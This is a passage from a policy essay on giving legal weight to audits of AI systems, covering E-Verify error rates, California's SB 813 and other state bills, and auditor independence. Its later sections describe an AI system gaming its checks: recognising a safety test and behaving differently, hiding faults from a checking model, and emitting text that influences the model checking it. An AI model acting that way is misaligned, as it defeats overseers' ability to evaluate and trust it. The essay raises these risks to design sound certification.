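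Holland & Hart's *Worksite Enforcement and E-Verify* summarises a 2009 study for the Department of Homeland Security. E-Verify was wrong about fewer than 1% of authorised workers, but it passed 54% of unauthorised ones, mainly because they used someone else's identity. It could correctly match the details a worker gave to the records even though the worker was unauthorised, much as a model can correctly read a report about the wrong pump. These figures are old, but they show why a legislature should consider the rate of false passes before it attaches a presumption to a pass.

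The errors also fell unevenly. Foreign-born workers with the right to work were 30 times more likely than American-born workers to receive an initial result that did not confirm their status. A limit on the average error rate, such as the 1% in the draft trigger, could similarly hide a high false-alarm rate for unusual products or small manufacturers. A regulator should therefore measure the error rate for each important group as well as the average.

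### What legislators have adopted

No legislature is known to have enacted an automatability trigger, but some American states have considered giving legal weight to audits of AI systems by outside organisations. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a model in which an AI company volunteers for certification by an independent organisation and receives some protection from liability in return.

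California's bill SB 813 became weaker as it moved through the legislature. An earlier version, summarised by Plural Policy, would have presumed that the developer of a certified AI model had exercised reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. The version the governor signed on 9 September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), instead makes an audit that follows the recognised standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm.

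The Californian law does not require any company to have an audit. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. Applicants must disclose the technologies and methods they plan to use, so an auditor could use a language model. The state would designate the organisation, not its software, which keeps someone answerable for the finding.

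Other states are moving more cautiously. Fathom (2026), the group that sponsored the Californian bill, reports that Virginia ordered a study of such organisations in April 2026 and that Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot programme. The Ohio General Assembly's bill, *H. B. No. 628*, would create a licence for such organisations.

### When the certified product is itself an AI system

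Under the AI Act, the provider of software that ranks job applicants will normally assess its own system. If it uses a language model to do this, it can choose the model, write the instructions and repeat the check until the system passes. A presumption of compliance based on that result would let the provider grant itself legal protection.

Independence from the provider is therefore the first requirement. The Californian law lets an auditor accept a normal fee from the company it assesses, but the fee may not depend on the result and the company may not control the auditor. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a stricter proposal from Anthropic, under which the evaluator would have no financial interest in the developer. The evaluator would also see the developer's unredacted risk report and most capable models, and could publish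 its criticisms.

Automation adds a problem that these rules do not address. A certifier may be financially independent of a developer and still run its checking tool on that developer's language model. The developer could then change or withdraw the model used to assess its own product. To avoid this, the certifier needs to control a fixed copy of a model, preferably one from another company. Another company's model may still share some blind spots with the product, so the certifier also needs tests whose results do not depend on a model's judgement.

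Marino and Lane suggest that an auditor or a regulator could run the Inspector while the developer runs the Mechanic. The developer could then keep some material confidential, but an Inspector with less access can give only a vaguer diagnosis. It may also have to rely on information about training data that it has not examined. Researchers are working on ways to verify such information without direct access to the data, known as remote attestation, but Marino and Lane describe it as an open problem.

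The repair loop can also undermine the check. If the Mechanic keeps changing the system until the Inspector finds no violation, it may remove the fault or turn it into one the Inspector cannot detect. Developers could also hide faults deliberately by training a system on the checker's verdicts. The certifier should therefore reserve a separate set of tests for the final decision.

An AI system may also behave differently when someone tests it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test ran. A language model could learn to recognise a safety test without anyone programming it to. Its output could also contain text that influences the model checking it. A certifier can make its tests resemble ordinary use and compare the results with records from real customers, though a very capable system might still recognise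 the tests.

O'Keefe and Frazier imagine a regulator with its own AI that could answer a company's questions within seconds. O'Keefe suggested in the podcast that the company could keep a record of the answer and show it if the regulator later objected. This would be fairer than relying on a tool that the company chose. But a company could submit thousands of slightly different descriptions of its product until one received approval. The regulator would have to record every question and protect the company only if the approved description was accurate.

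Someone also has to certify the certifying AI. If another AI system does this, the same doubts apply to it. Accreditation bodies already check human certifiers, partly by watching them work. To test an AI certifier, they could give it a mix of sound hiring systems and ones built with known faults, such as marking down applicants over 50, and count how many of the faulty systems it passes.
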